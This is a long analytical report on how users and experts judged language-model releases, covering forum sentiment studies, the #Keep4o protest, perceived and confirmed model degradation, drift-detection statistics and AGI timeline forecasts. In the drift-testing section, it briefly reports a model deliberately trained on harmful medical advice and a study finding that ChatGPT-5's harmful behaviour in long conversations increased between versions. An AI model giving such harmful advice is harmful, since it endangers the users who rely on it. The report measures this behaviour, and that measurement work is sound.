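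Measured sentiment depends heavily on the method. Rahimzadeh and colleagues classed 38% of posts as negative, 20% as positive and 42% as neutral. *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* (Katta, 2025) classed 54% of 10,733 comments about ChatGPT and DeepSeek as positive and 25.8% as negative. Katta chose the discussions by hand and used a program that scores individual words. Such a program can count "like" as praise in "it looks like an error", and "like" was one of the most common words in the comments. Katta's result is weak evidence about Reddit's mood, but the contrast between the studies is a good reason to look at changes measured with one method and ignore the absolute level.

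### Slow trends from 2022 to 2025

The share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. The neutral share fell from about 45% to 33%, and the positive share hardly changed. Posts about Google's models followed a similar but slightly weaker trend. Posts about Meta's models became more positive, and those about xAI's and DeepSeek's models showed no clear trend in about a year of data.

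Anthropic was the only company whose share of negative posts fell while its share of positive posts rose. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% and the positive share rose from roughly 20% to 35%. Positive posts overtook negative ones in the week of 20 October 2025 and stayed ahead until the end of the year. Comparing only the start and end points probably exaggerates the change, because few people posted about Claude in 2023. A trend line fitted to all the weeks, which is less sensitive to unusual weeks, implies that the negative share fell by about 14 points instead of 22.

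OpenAI's models improved greatly over those three years, so the rise in criticism can't mean they became less capable. People may have come to expect more. The forums also gained millions of new users with different needs, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues did not measure how much of the trend came from them. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic, whose coding tool, Claude Code, attracted many programmers in 2025.

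### Changes around single releases

Opinion changed detectably after 17 of the 35 releases. With 35 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about two such results, so most of the 17 changes are probably real. But the balance of opinion stayed roughly the same after about half of the releases, including Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and Grok 4.

Llama 4 is a surprising member of that group, given the scandal over its Arena ranking. The share of negative posts about it rose by only 1.7 points. However, the study had only 275 posts from before the release and 322 from after it, so the margin of error is roughly 8 points either way, and the study could easily have missed a moderate backlash.

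The table gives the changes for eight releases, in percentage points.

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2,264 | 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 331 | 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
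| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| Claude 4.1 (August 2025) | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Claude 4.5 (September 2025) | 2,695 | 2,206 | +4.0 | −7.7 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |

To find out what users were reacting to, Rahimzadeh and colleagues had the language model list recurring themes, which they merged into 236. Each theme came with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the writer complains about losing a feature. The language model processed the posts in 365 batches and checked each post only against the themes from its own batch. If it missed a theme in a batch, that theme could not be counted there, so some rises from zero may be artefacts. The researchers also read 20 posts for each theme they discuss.

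OpenAI's launch demonstration of GPT-4o showed it holding a spoken conversation and seeing through a phone's camera, but users couldn't yet do most of this. The share of posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change in any theme in the study. The share about who had access rose by 7.1 points, as did the share about prices and limits. Yet the change in sentiment was small enough to be chance. One likely reason is that many people were asking when the features would arrive, and the researchers had told the language model rating the posts to treat questions as neutral unless the writer also reported a good or bad experience.

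**DeepSeek R1.** Besides the errors and failed logins, users complained that the model refused politically sensitive questions or deleted its answers to them. The share of posts comparing R1 with other models rose by 11.2 points. These posts contained more praise than those on any other growing theme, mostly for R1's ability and low price.

After Grok 3's release, the share of neutral opinions fell by 12 percentage points as both praise and criticism grew, although the rise in praise alone could be due to chance. Musk had promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and users argued about whether Grok 3 censored answers and whose politics it reflected, so some of the reaction was to Musk.

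The most favourable change in the study followed the release of Claude 4. Complaints about unreliable behaviour fell, although complaints about prices and limits rose by 3.1 points. The improvement can't be credited to the model alone, because Anthropic made Claude Code generally available at the same time. Mentions of Claude Code rose from 13 before the release to 64 after it, in samples of 100 posts from the themes that changed most.

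The rise in criticism after Claude 4.1 coincided with new weekly usage limits and a fault that Anthropic acknowledged in late August. After Claude 4.5, the negative share fell by 7.7 points, more than reversing the earlier 6.4-point rise in under four months.

**GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.** After GPT-5 replaced the older models, the share of posts describing a drop in performance rose by 9.3 points, and the share about lost features rose by 6.8. The reaction was quick: when Rahimzadeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with only about nine days on each side of the release, the changes in themes correlated at 0.78 with those in the full window. GPT-5.1 then recovered most of the lost praise (3.1 of 3.5 points) but removed only about two-fifths of the added criticism (4.3 of 10.3). Complaints about lost features fell by 9.2 points, while several narrower technical complaints increased. Users had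 mostly calmed down but showed little new enthusiasm.

### How much newcomers contributed to the R1 backlash

The R1 figures make it possible to roughly separate the conversion effect from the composition effect. "Earlier posters" are people who were posting about DeepSeek before the release, and "newcomers" are everyone else. The conversion effect is the change in the earlier posters' negative share, multiplied by their share of the posts after the release. Newcomers account for the rest of the swing.

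The group sizes after the release are the better weights here. Using the sizes from before the release would give earlier posters a weight of 100%, so any change in their opinion would count in full even if they wrote very few of the later posts.

If earlier posters kept posting at their old rate, they wrote only 5.3% of the later posts. Even if none of their posts had been negative before the release and all of them were negative afterwards, their change of opinion would explain only 5.3 points of the 16-point rise in the share of negative posts. A more realistic change, from 25% negative to 55%, would explain 1.6 points. Newcomers therefore account for at least 10.7 points and probably for more than 14.

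The assumption about posting rates is the weak step, because a release that attracts newcomers probably excites earlier posters too. If the earlier posters had posted three times as often, they would have written about 16% of the later posts, and the same 30-point change in their opinions would have contributed 4.8 points to the swing. For a 30-point change to produce the whole swing, they would have had to write more than half of the later posts, which would mean posting at about ten times their previous rate.

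Most newcomers probably came because they had heard that R1 was good, and then couldn't use it, so the calculation doesn't mean that they arrived with a low opinion of DeepSeek. They also didn't stay long. In the 25 days before DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, Rahimzadeh and colleagues counted 136 posts, almost as few as before R1.

The same reasoning gives much looser limits for other releases. Earlier posters could have written at most about 18% of the posts after Grok 3, a third of those after Claude 4, and 83% of those after GPT-5. The anger at GPT-5 could therefore have come almost entirely from people who changed their minds. The post counts can't confirm this, because new posters may have replaced earlier ones while the number of posts stayed about the same.

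Research that followed individual Reddit users suggests that a forum's overall opinion may shift because different people are posting, rather than because individuals change their minds. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, analysed 5.1 billion comments from 14 years of Reddit. They placed each community on a left–right scale based on where else its members commented, then tracked where each person commented. Political discussion on Reddit became much more polarised around the 2016 US election, but individuals rarely moved towards the extremes. New and newly political users accounted for a disproportionate share of the change. Opinions of a chatbot are probably easier to change than political loyalties, so this is only a reason for caution when interpreting changes in forum opinion about GPT-5.

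Interest in other models has also come in short bursts. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) counted mentions of five model families by members of 17 communities on the social network Bluesky between January 2025 and August 2026. DeepSeek had the highest peak, at R1's launch, then fell to a low level and stayed there. Mentions of ChatGPT peaked at GPT-5's launch and returned to their previous level. Claude was the exception, with mentions that rose in early 2026 and stayed high. These post counts don't measure approval.

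Huynh and colleagues also modelled why people joined the discussion of R1. In their model, a person's chance of joining in a given hour combines a direct reaction to the news with an effect that grows with the number of accounts they follow that posted about R1 in the past day. The communities with the strongest direct reaction were not always the ones where discussion spread most easily between members. This matters when counting opinions, because posts that spread from member to member are less independent than posts by people who each tried the model.

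### The #Keep4o protest

The withdrawal of GPT-4o provoked an organised #Keep4o campaign on X. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and sorted them by the kind of loss they described. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical help, and about 27% described emotional attachment to it; 6% described both. One user wrote that a companion called Rui could not exist without GPT-4o. Better benchmark scores for GPT-5 would have done little to satisfy either group, since one had built its working habits around the old model and the other had lost something it considered irreplaceable.

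Lai also tested whether being denied a choice led users to move from private disappointment to demanding rights. A program searched the posts for words such as "forced" or "imposed" and for words about rights, consent and user control. Of the 31 posts with forceful language about lost choice, 52% also used words about rights, consent or control, compared with 15% of the 1,410 posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. Language about grief and friendship was no more common in the forceful posts.

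This is suggestive evidence at best. With 31 posts, the margin of error on the 52% is about 18 points either way. The word lists also matched only about one in eight of the posts that human readers thought described an explicit loss of choice. A single phrase could put a post in both groups, because "removed without consent" counted as forceful language and "consent" counted as a demand for rights.

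The campaign continued after GPT-4o returned. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting spiked in August, rose again when OpenAI changed how it handled the model, and was highest around 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Only 2% of all posts with a clear meaning were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o.

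Part of the apparent recovery on Reddit after GPT-5.1 may be the end of an unusually bad few weeks, which would fit the 10.6-point fall in complaints about restrictions and censorship. Wu's 46-day "before" window opened on 27 September 2025, the day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

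The protest was intense but came from few people. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts Lai studied, and more than half of the 381 accounts posted only once. Wu counted 6,270 accounts over eight months, fewer than one for every 100,000 people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025. Many more users may have agreed without posting. But people who use a hashtag like #Keep4o already support the cause, so their posts can show why supporters were upset but not how many users shared their view.

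### Developers who use Visual Studio Code

Programmers who report problems with their tools differ from other forum users because they want a particular fault fixed. In *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026) studied the public issue tracker of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, where users report faults and request features. They found 43,806 reports containing AI-related words from January 2021 to early June 2026, of which a classifier identified 25,227 as being about AI. The number of reports with those words rose from 3,168 in 2024 to 20,278 in 2025, as Microsoft built a chat assistant and then AI agents into the editor.

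Rumriankit and colleagues recorded what people wrote about but not whether they approved. In a sample of 169 AI-related reports, 49% concerned faults, 21% productivity and workflow, and 9% security, which included trouble signing in. Only 2.4% concerned invented answers, a risk that gets far more attention in surveys and research papers. Users of this tracker mostly wrote about failures to respond, configuration, quotas and bills. Much of the discussion was about the product around the model, as it was on Reddit after R1 and GPT-5.

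The subjects of the reports changed over time from code completion to chat and then to agents. When the researchers analyzed only the AI-related reports, no topic declined significantly. In their first analysis, 17 of 122 topics had seemed to decline, including automatic code completion, but they concluded that these declines were composition effects. For example, if reports about one topic grew from 300 in 2024 to 1,000 in 2025, its share of all the reports would still fall from 9.5% to 4.9% because the total grew faster.

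The growth in reports doesn't show that developers came to dislike AI tools, because more people were using the tools and few would open a report to say that an assistant had worked well. Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into the editor, so other programming communities may have different complaints. Only one person interpreted the topics, with help from an AI system, so the broad shift towards agents is more reliable than the exact percentages.

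## Why users come to think a model has got worse

Some models get good reviews at launch, and weeks later their users say the maker has weakened them. This perceived decline is a familiar complaint on forums. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, a customer described a "honeymoon phase" after which performance slowly degrades. The customer said GPT-5.5 had done a great deal of reliable work a month earlier, but they were now using a rival model to correct its errors. Another user had also noticed a decline but thought people were exaggerating it.

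### Four possible causes

The maker may have changed the model, its settings, its hidden instructions or its usage limits. If so, complaints should start around one date, come from users of one product, and continue until the maker reverses the change. People who rerun their old prompts in that product should get noticeably different results.

A fault in the serving system, the hardware and software that run the model, also starts abruptly, but often some users get bad answers while others on the same plan notice nothing. GPT-5's broken router on launch day was one such fault. These faults can also cause strange symptoms, such as Thai characters in an English reply.

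Sometimes the users change while the model stays the same. They give it harder tasks as they come to trust it, and with practice they notice errors they used to miss. These complaints should build up gradually, and rerunning old prompts should show no change. There is some evidence that new kinds of request put older models at a disadvantage. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on earlier prompts with models trained on prompts from the same period as the test. Models lost more often the older their training prompts were at the time of the test.

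The last cause is chance, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of a user's tasks and the user gives it ten a day. At least half will fail on about 3% of days, which gives the user about a 63% chance of at least one such day in a month. Among a million such users, about 33,000 would have a day that bad on any given date, and they are more likely to post about it than people who had an ordinary day. Anyone who adopted the model after a lucky first week will probably see a decline, because later results will tend to be closer to average.

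### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

By the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts believed that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save on computing costs, which OpenAI denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported large drops on some tasks. In the revised version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

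The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in a model's behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. A model's capabilities come mostly from a long and expensive first round of training, which companies don't repeat. Later, cheaper training can greatly change how the model responds to a given prompt.

The paper's first version tested only prime numbers, so Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite ones. The March model called almost every number prime, and the June model called almost every number composite. Neither model could tell primes from composites, and the apparent collapse in accuracy came from a change in the answer the model guessed.

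Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers to their test, but this only partly answers the objection. The June model labelled 99.7% of all the numbers composite, so it scored about half. The March model scored 84%, but this is weak evidence that it could test for primes, because a model could get the same score by checking only the last digit. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the test's range end in an even digit or a 5, so a model that called those composite and everything else prime would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the composites right. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to prevent such shortcuts. The matching score doesn't prove that GPT-4 used one, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou judged its reasoning mostly sound in the eight answers they read.

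The drop in working code is easier to explain. The June model put formatting marks around its programs, which made the automatic checker reject them. With the marks removed, the share that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the newer model wrote better code.

Users still had reason to complain. If a company fed GPT-4's output straight into other software, that software would have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability. The change also went well beyond random variation, at least for GPT-3.5, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou also tested. When they asked one version the same opinion questions twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it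 was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were seeing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He also criticised OpenAI for changing its models without publishing release notes.

### Faults that makers confirmed

Anthropic has twice published detailed reports confirming that users who complained were right. The table lists the six changes it found.

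| Change | In effect | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to early September 2025 | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray foreign characters and obvious errors in code |
| Bug in how the system picks the next word | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Occasional loss of the likeliest word |
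| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Faster but less intelligent answers |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Worse code |

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August 2025 a routine load-balancing change made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some users had long runs of bad answers while others had none.

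Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It publicly confirmed the problem on 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began (Willison 2025). It published a full explanation on 17 September. The company's own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

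The 2026 case took even longer. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers had cancelled and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, after its tests found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it explained the change in an in-product message. Most users kept the new default, and many of them concluded that Claude had become less intelligent. The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later showed a drop, of 3% in one test.

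OpenAI's investigations were less conclusive. After complaints about Codex, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large fault. The team blamed a combination of shifting behaviour, partly due to new features, and several smaller problems. In May 2026, according to *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Thibault Sottiaux said the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" complaints about GPT-5.5.

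### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Users' standards also rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) showed this with blind votes from Arena, where visitors could vote that both answers were bad, as well as choose one or declare a tie. Of the roughly 1.8 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024, the study kept the 1.26 million that compared two models with fixed versions.

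Voters comparing the same pairs of unchanged models found fewer of the answers acceptable over time, but they still preferred the same models. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Such votes made up 17.1% of the total over the whole period. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters who did choose an answer kept picking the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend in 2024.

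Among voters seen for at least a month, the share of such votes rose by 1.90 points a month, so the same people became harsher (a conversion effect). Newcomers also started out harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived (a composition effect). Chen, Zheng and Zhu identified voters by network address, so an office might count as one person, but that is unlikely to produce such a steady rise.

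Harder questions explain little of the rise, which was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with a single message. The researchers had labels for the prompts but not their text, so they could have missed a subtler change in the prompts. They also can't tell whether voters came to expect more or looked more closely. Their data end in August 2024, and Arena's visitors are unusually interested in comparing models.

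The effect is still large enough to mislead a company that watches its ratings. Of 18 fixed models with many votes, 17 showed a significant rise in rejections, so their makers could have wrongly concluded that the models had got worse. Subtracting the trend measured on other models' contests reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Tests that separate the causes

Anyone can rerun a fixed set of prompts every day. If the scores hold steady while complaints grow, the users' standards or tasks have probably changed. The prompts have to run through the product people are complaining about. The three Claude Code problems in the spring of 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, so a daily API test would have missed them all. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that avoids this by running 50 coding tasks a day in Claude Code itself.

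Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to learn how large a difference chance alone produces. Testers should also keep the reasoning setting constant. Kaplan trained a small model on harmful medical advice and found that its answers hardly changed when it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose.

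A cheaper test can detect that a model has changed, but not whether its answers got worse. Some APIs return the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 services that host models and looked for lasting shifts in those probabilities. They estimate that this costs 14 cents a year per service, compared with $332 for running a small benchmark as often. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them among the 19 OpenAI services. All but three involved models with published weights, which outside companies often host, so the same model can behave differently depending on who runs it.

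Many makers also offer dated versions that they promise not to alter. If the product does worse on a set of prompts and the dated version doesn't, the likely cause is a newer model or a change in the software around it. If neither does worse, the complaints are probably due to the users or to chance. Makers don't make the same promise for undated names. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 through the same undated name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

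A blind comparison can show whether a model has got worse and whether its users' standards have risen. Researchers can save the model's answers from launch week, collect new answers to the same prompts, and have people choose between them without knowing which is which. If people usually prefer the old answers, the model or product has got worse. If they split evenly but reject more of the old answers than people did at launch, their standards have risen.

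### How many runs it takes to detect a five-point fall

Suppose a coding agent's success rate falls from 70% to 65%. We want an 80% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The sample-size method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives, for different tasks in each period:

runs per period = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error risks. The result is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,370 runs before the fall and 1,370 after it. At 50 runs a day, the second batch would take about four weeks, while the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning lasted 15 days.

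Testing a model on the same tasks in both periods takes fewer runs than using different tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that only tasks whose result changes between success and failure are informative. If 12.5% of tasks go from success to failure and 7.5% go the other way, about 620 runs per period are enough to detect the 5-point drop in the success rate (7.85 × (0.20 − 0.05²) / 0.0025).

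A fault that affects only some requests is much harder for the maker to detect. Suppose a fault cuts the success rate from 70% to 40% on the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests, as in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error, the average success rate falls by 4.8 points. If it affects 0.8%, the average falls by only 0.24 points, and detecting that would take about 570,000 runs per period if the tasks differed between periods. But a user whose requests all go to a faulty server sees the whole 30-point fall, and could detect it with about 40 tasks before and 40 after. Some users can therefore have good evidence of a fault that the maker's average doesn't show.

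### How far complaints can serve as an alarm

Complaints that a model has got worse are weak evidence on their own, because people make them about almost every widely used model, and rising standards would produce them even if no model changed. Their timing and content are more informative. Rising standards or chance can't easily explain a sudden increase on one date when people doing different work report the same specific symptom. On 29 August 2025, the day Anthropic changed its load balancing, negative reports about Claude jumped, but the company didn't immediately connect the two. In 2026, users' reports of forgetfulness and repetition matched the effects of the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults.

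A cluster of complaints justifies running tests within days, but it is poor evidence about the cause. Users can't easily tell a serving fault from a deliberate cut in quality, and Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand. The published cases also don't show how often waves of complaints reflect real faults, because makers have more reason to write a long report when they find a fault.

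The absence of a sudden jump in complaints doesn't show that a model is working properly. Anthropic's routing error had been degrading some answers for 24 days before negative reports spiked.

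## Why expert opinion reversed twice between early 2025 and early 2026

Forum users mostly judge the product in front of them, but AI experts also judge how fast the whole field is moving, usually by giving a timeline, the date by which they expect AGI or a similar milestone. Many experts brought their dates forward in early 2025, pushed them back in the second half of the year, and brought them forward again from December.

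### From o1 to Claude Code

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced the reasoning models o1 and o3, which solved problems in mathematics, logic and programming that had defeated earlier models. The heads of AI companies then made bolder forecasts. In January 2025 Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, usually more cautious, thought AGI was probably three to five years away, according to Wiblin's history of the year for 80,000 Hours (2026). In April, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and then improve itself very quickly. Many readers took the title as a prediction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did think 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not, were somewhat later.

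The excitement faded in the second half of 2025. Reasoning models still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. GPT-5 had a faulty launch in August, and many people took it as a sign that progress had stalled. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a series of interviews about what AI still lacked, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. By October much of the industry thought AI agents were too unreliable to use.

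Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November. Over December, tens of thousands of programmers who used it through Claude Code reported that they could leave it to finish substantial projects alone. On the same day in early February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and both companies claimed the new models had helped develop themselves.

### Andrej Karpathy's change of view

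Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and a widely followed programmer, changed his mind in about two months. When Patel asked him about the bottlenecks for AI agents on the podcast of 17 October 2025, he replied "Actually making it work" (reprinted by the forecasting company FutureSearch, 2025). According to Wiblin, Karpathy also called agents slop and thought they would need another decade. In December, after trying the new coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared their effect on the profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

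The two statements are partly about different things. In October he was discussing how long it would take to make agents work, and in December he was describing how they were already changing programming, the field in which they had improved most. He could have kept his ten-year estimate for agents that do other kinds of work without contradicting himself. But his view of programming did change a lot, and he had good reasons. Anthropic had released a better model, he had tried it on work he knows well, and thousands of other programmers reported the same experience.

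### How far the forecast dates moved

At the start of 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031. By January 2026 they expected it in November 2033, a delay of 28 months.

Part of that delay may be automatic. Suppose forecasters think AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. Their median on Metaculus in January 2025 was 6.5 years away, which implies a chance of about 10% a year. If a year passes without AGI and they learn nothing else, the median is still 6.5 years away, so the forecast date moves 12 months later. Bad news would then explain only the other 16 months. If forecasters had thought AGI in 2025 was nearly impossible, the automatic delay would be smaller and news would explain more of the change. The automatic effect always pushes dates later, so forecasters need good news to bring a date forward.

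The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has published its forecasters' dates for AGI in unusual detail. The forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. By AGI they mean AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The table combines dates from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) with those implied by its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

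| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's dates followed the general mood. He brought them forward by four years between mid-2024 and April 2025, pushed them back by four years, and then brought them forward again. Kokotajlo's dates did not follow the first swing. He had expected AGI in 2027 since December 2022, and o1 and o3 did not change that. In February 2025, when the excitement was near its height, he pushed his median back by a year. His main reason was an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, about how much would remain to be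 done after AI had mastered the benchmarks.

By April 2026 the mood had completely reversed, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had each moved earlier by less than half of the previous delay. In August a reader of the Project's next update pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was less than two and a half years away, or before early 2029. Lifland replied that the gap between the two forecasters had stayed about the same, which he found somewhat concerning.

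The Project also forecasts a milestone for programming alone, which it calls the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 in January 2026, mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. The August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and their ranges are very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance of one only after October 2070. The August forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so some of the change since April may be a change in the question.

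The Epoch Capabilities Index rose throughout this period. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours reported Epoch AI's finding that the best available model's score had risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. By July, Wiblin dated the change to September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived, and estimated the acceleration at two to three times. Other analyses of the data give a smaller acceleration, but he argues that even the most pessimistic one shows AI improving as fast in late 2025 as it ever had. GPT-5's score was in the middle of the faster trend.

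Anyone who thought in October 2025 that progress had stopped was therefore wrong. But many of the experts who pushed their dates back accepted that progress had been fast. They doubted that it would continue because they thought companies were running out of cheap ways to produce it. The index can't settle that question because it measures only models that exist.

### How steady progress can change opinion suddenly

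Wiblin thought Opus 4.5 was built with the same methods as earlier models, using more data and computing power. He saw no progress on supposed obstacles such as continual learning. He thought the chance of an error at each step of a long task had fallen low enough that delegating the task was quicker than doing it oneself.

The way errors accumulate over long tasks makes this plausible. Suppose a programming project takes 100 steps, an agent fails if it gets any step wrong, and each generation of models makes half as many errors as the last.

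| Generation | Errors per step | Chance of finishing the project |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 13% |
| Second | 1% | 37% |
| Third | 0.5% | 61% |
| Fourth | 0.25% | 78% |

A programmer who delegates only when success is more likely than failure will reject the first two generations and adopt the third. The programmer will think agents suddenly started working, although the error rate fell by the same proportion with each generation. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the actual change is probably less abrupt.

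Two other things compressed the change into a few weeks. AI companies had made coding agents their top priority and trained models specifically for them, so programming improved more than AI skills did on average. Claude Code also spread over the winter holidays, when programmers and others had time to experiment.

### The case for later dates in 2025

In his January account, Wiblin attributes the pessimism of 2025 mainly to technical findings. Companies had trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Earlier training in following instructions had carried over remarkably well to other tasks, so many people hoped these skills would carry over to tasks that a program can't check, but they mostly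 did not. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timeline, since it ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

This finding has held up fairly well. Opus 4.5 became good at working independently after Anthropic trained it on tasks that required independent work, so its success doesn't show that skill in mathematics carries over to everything else. In July 2026, Wiblin still considered the size of the carry-over one of the biggest unknowns.

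The argument about cost has held up less well. Wiblin estimated in January that more than two-thirds of reasoning models' improvement came from giving them more time to think. He argued that companies could go from no thinking time to a minute, but that there weren't enough chips in the world to give everyone's questions 100 minutes. If so, much of 2025's progress was a one-off gain.

By July he had partly withdrawn this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had studied METR's tasks and found that successful AI runs cost about 3% as much as a human, even as the tasks grew longer. Models were writing far more before answering mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks. The price of a given ability also falls quickly. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a hard reasoning benchmark, and a year later it matched that performance for $11 a question.

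The philosopher Toby Ord had also estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the earlier kind of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, a model can reason for hundreds of pages and learn at the end only whether its answer was right. But Ord's estimate relied on little data from o1 and o3, and several researchers replied that efficiency was irrelevant. Older models failed almost every software task that would take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they reasoned, and reinforcement learning let newer ones succeed at tasks that take people hours.

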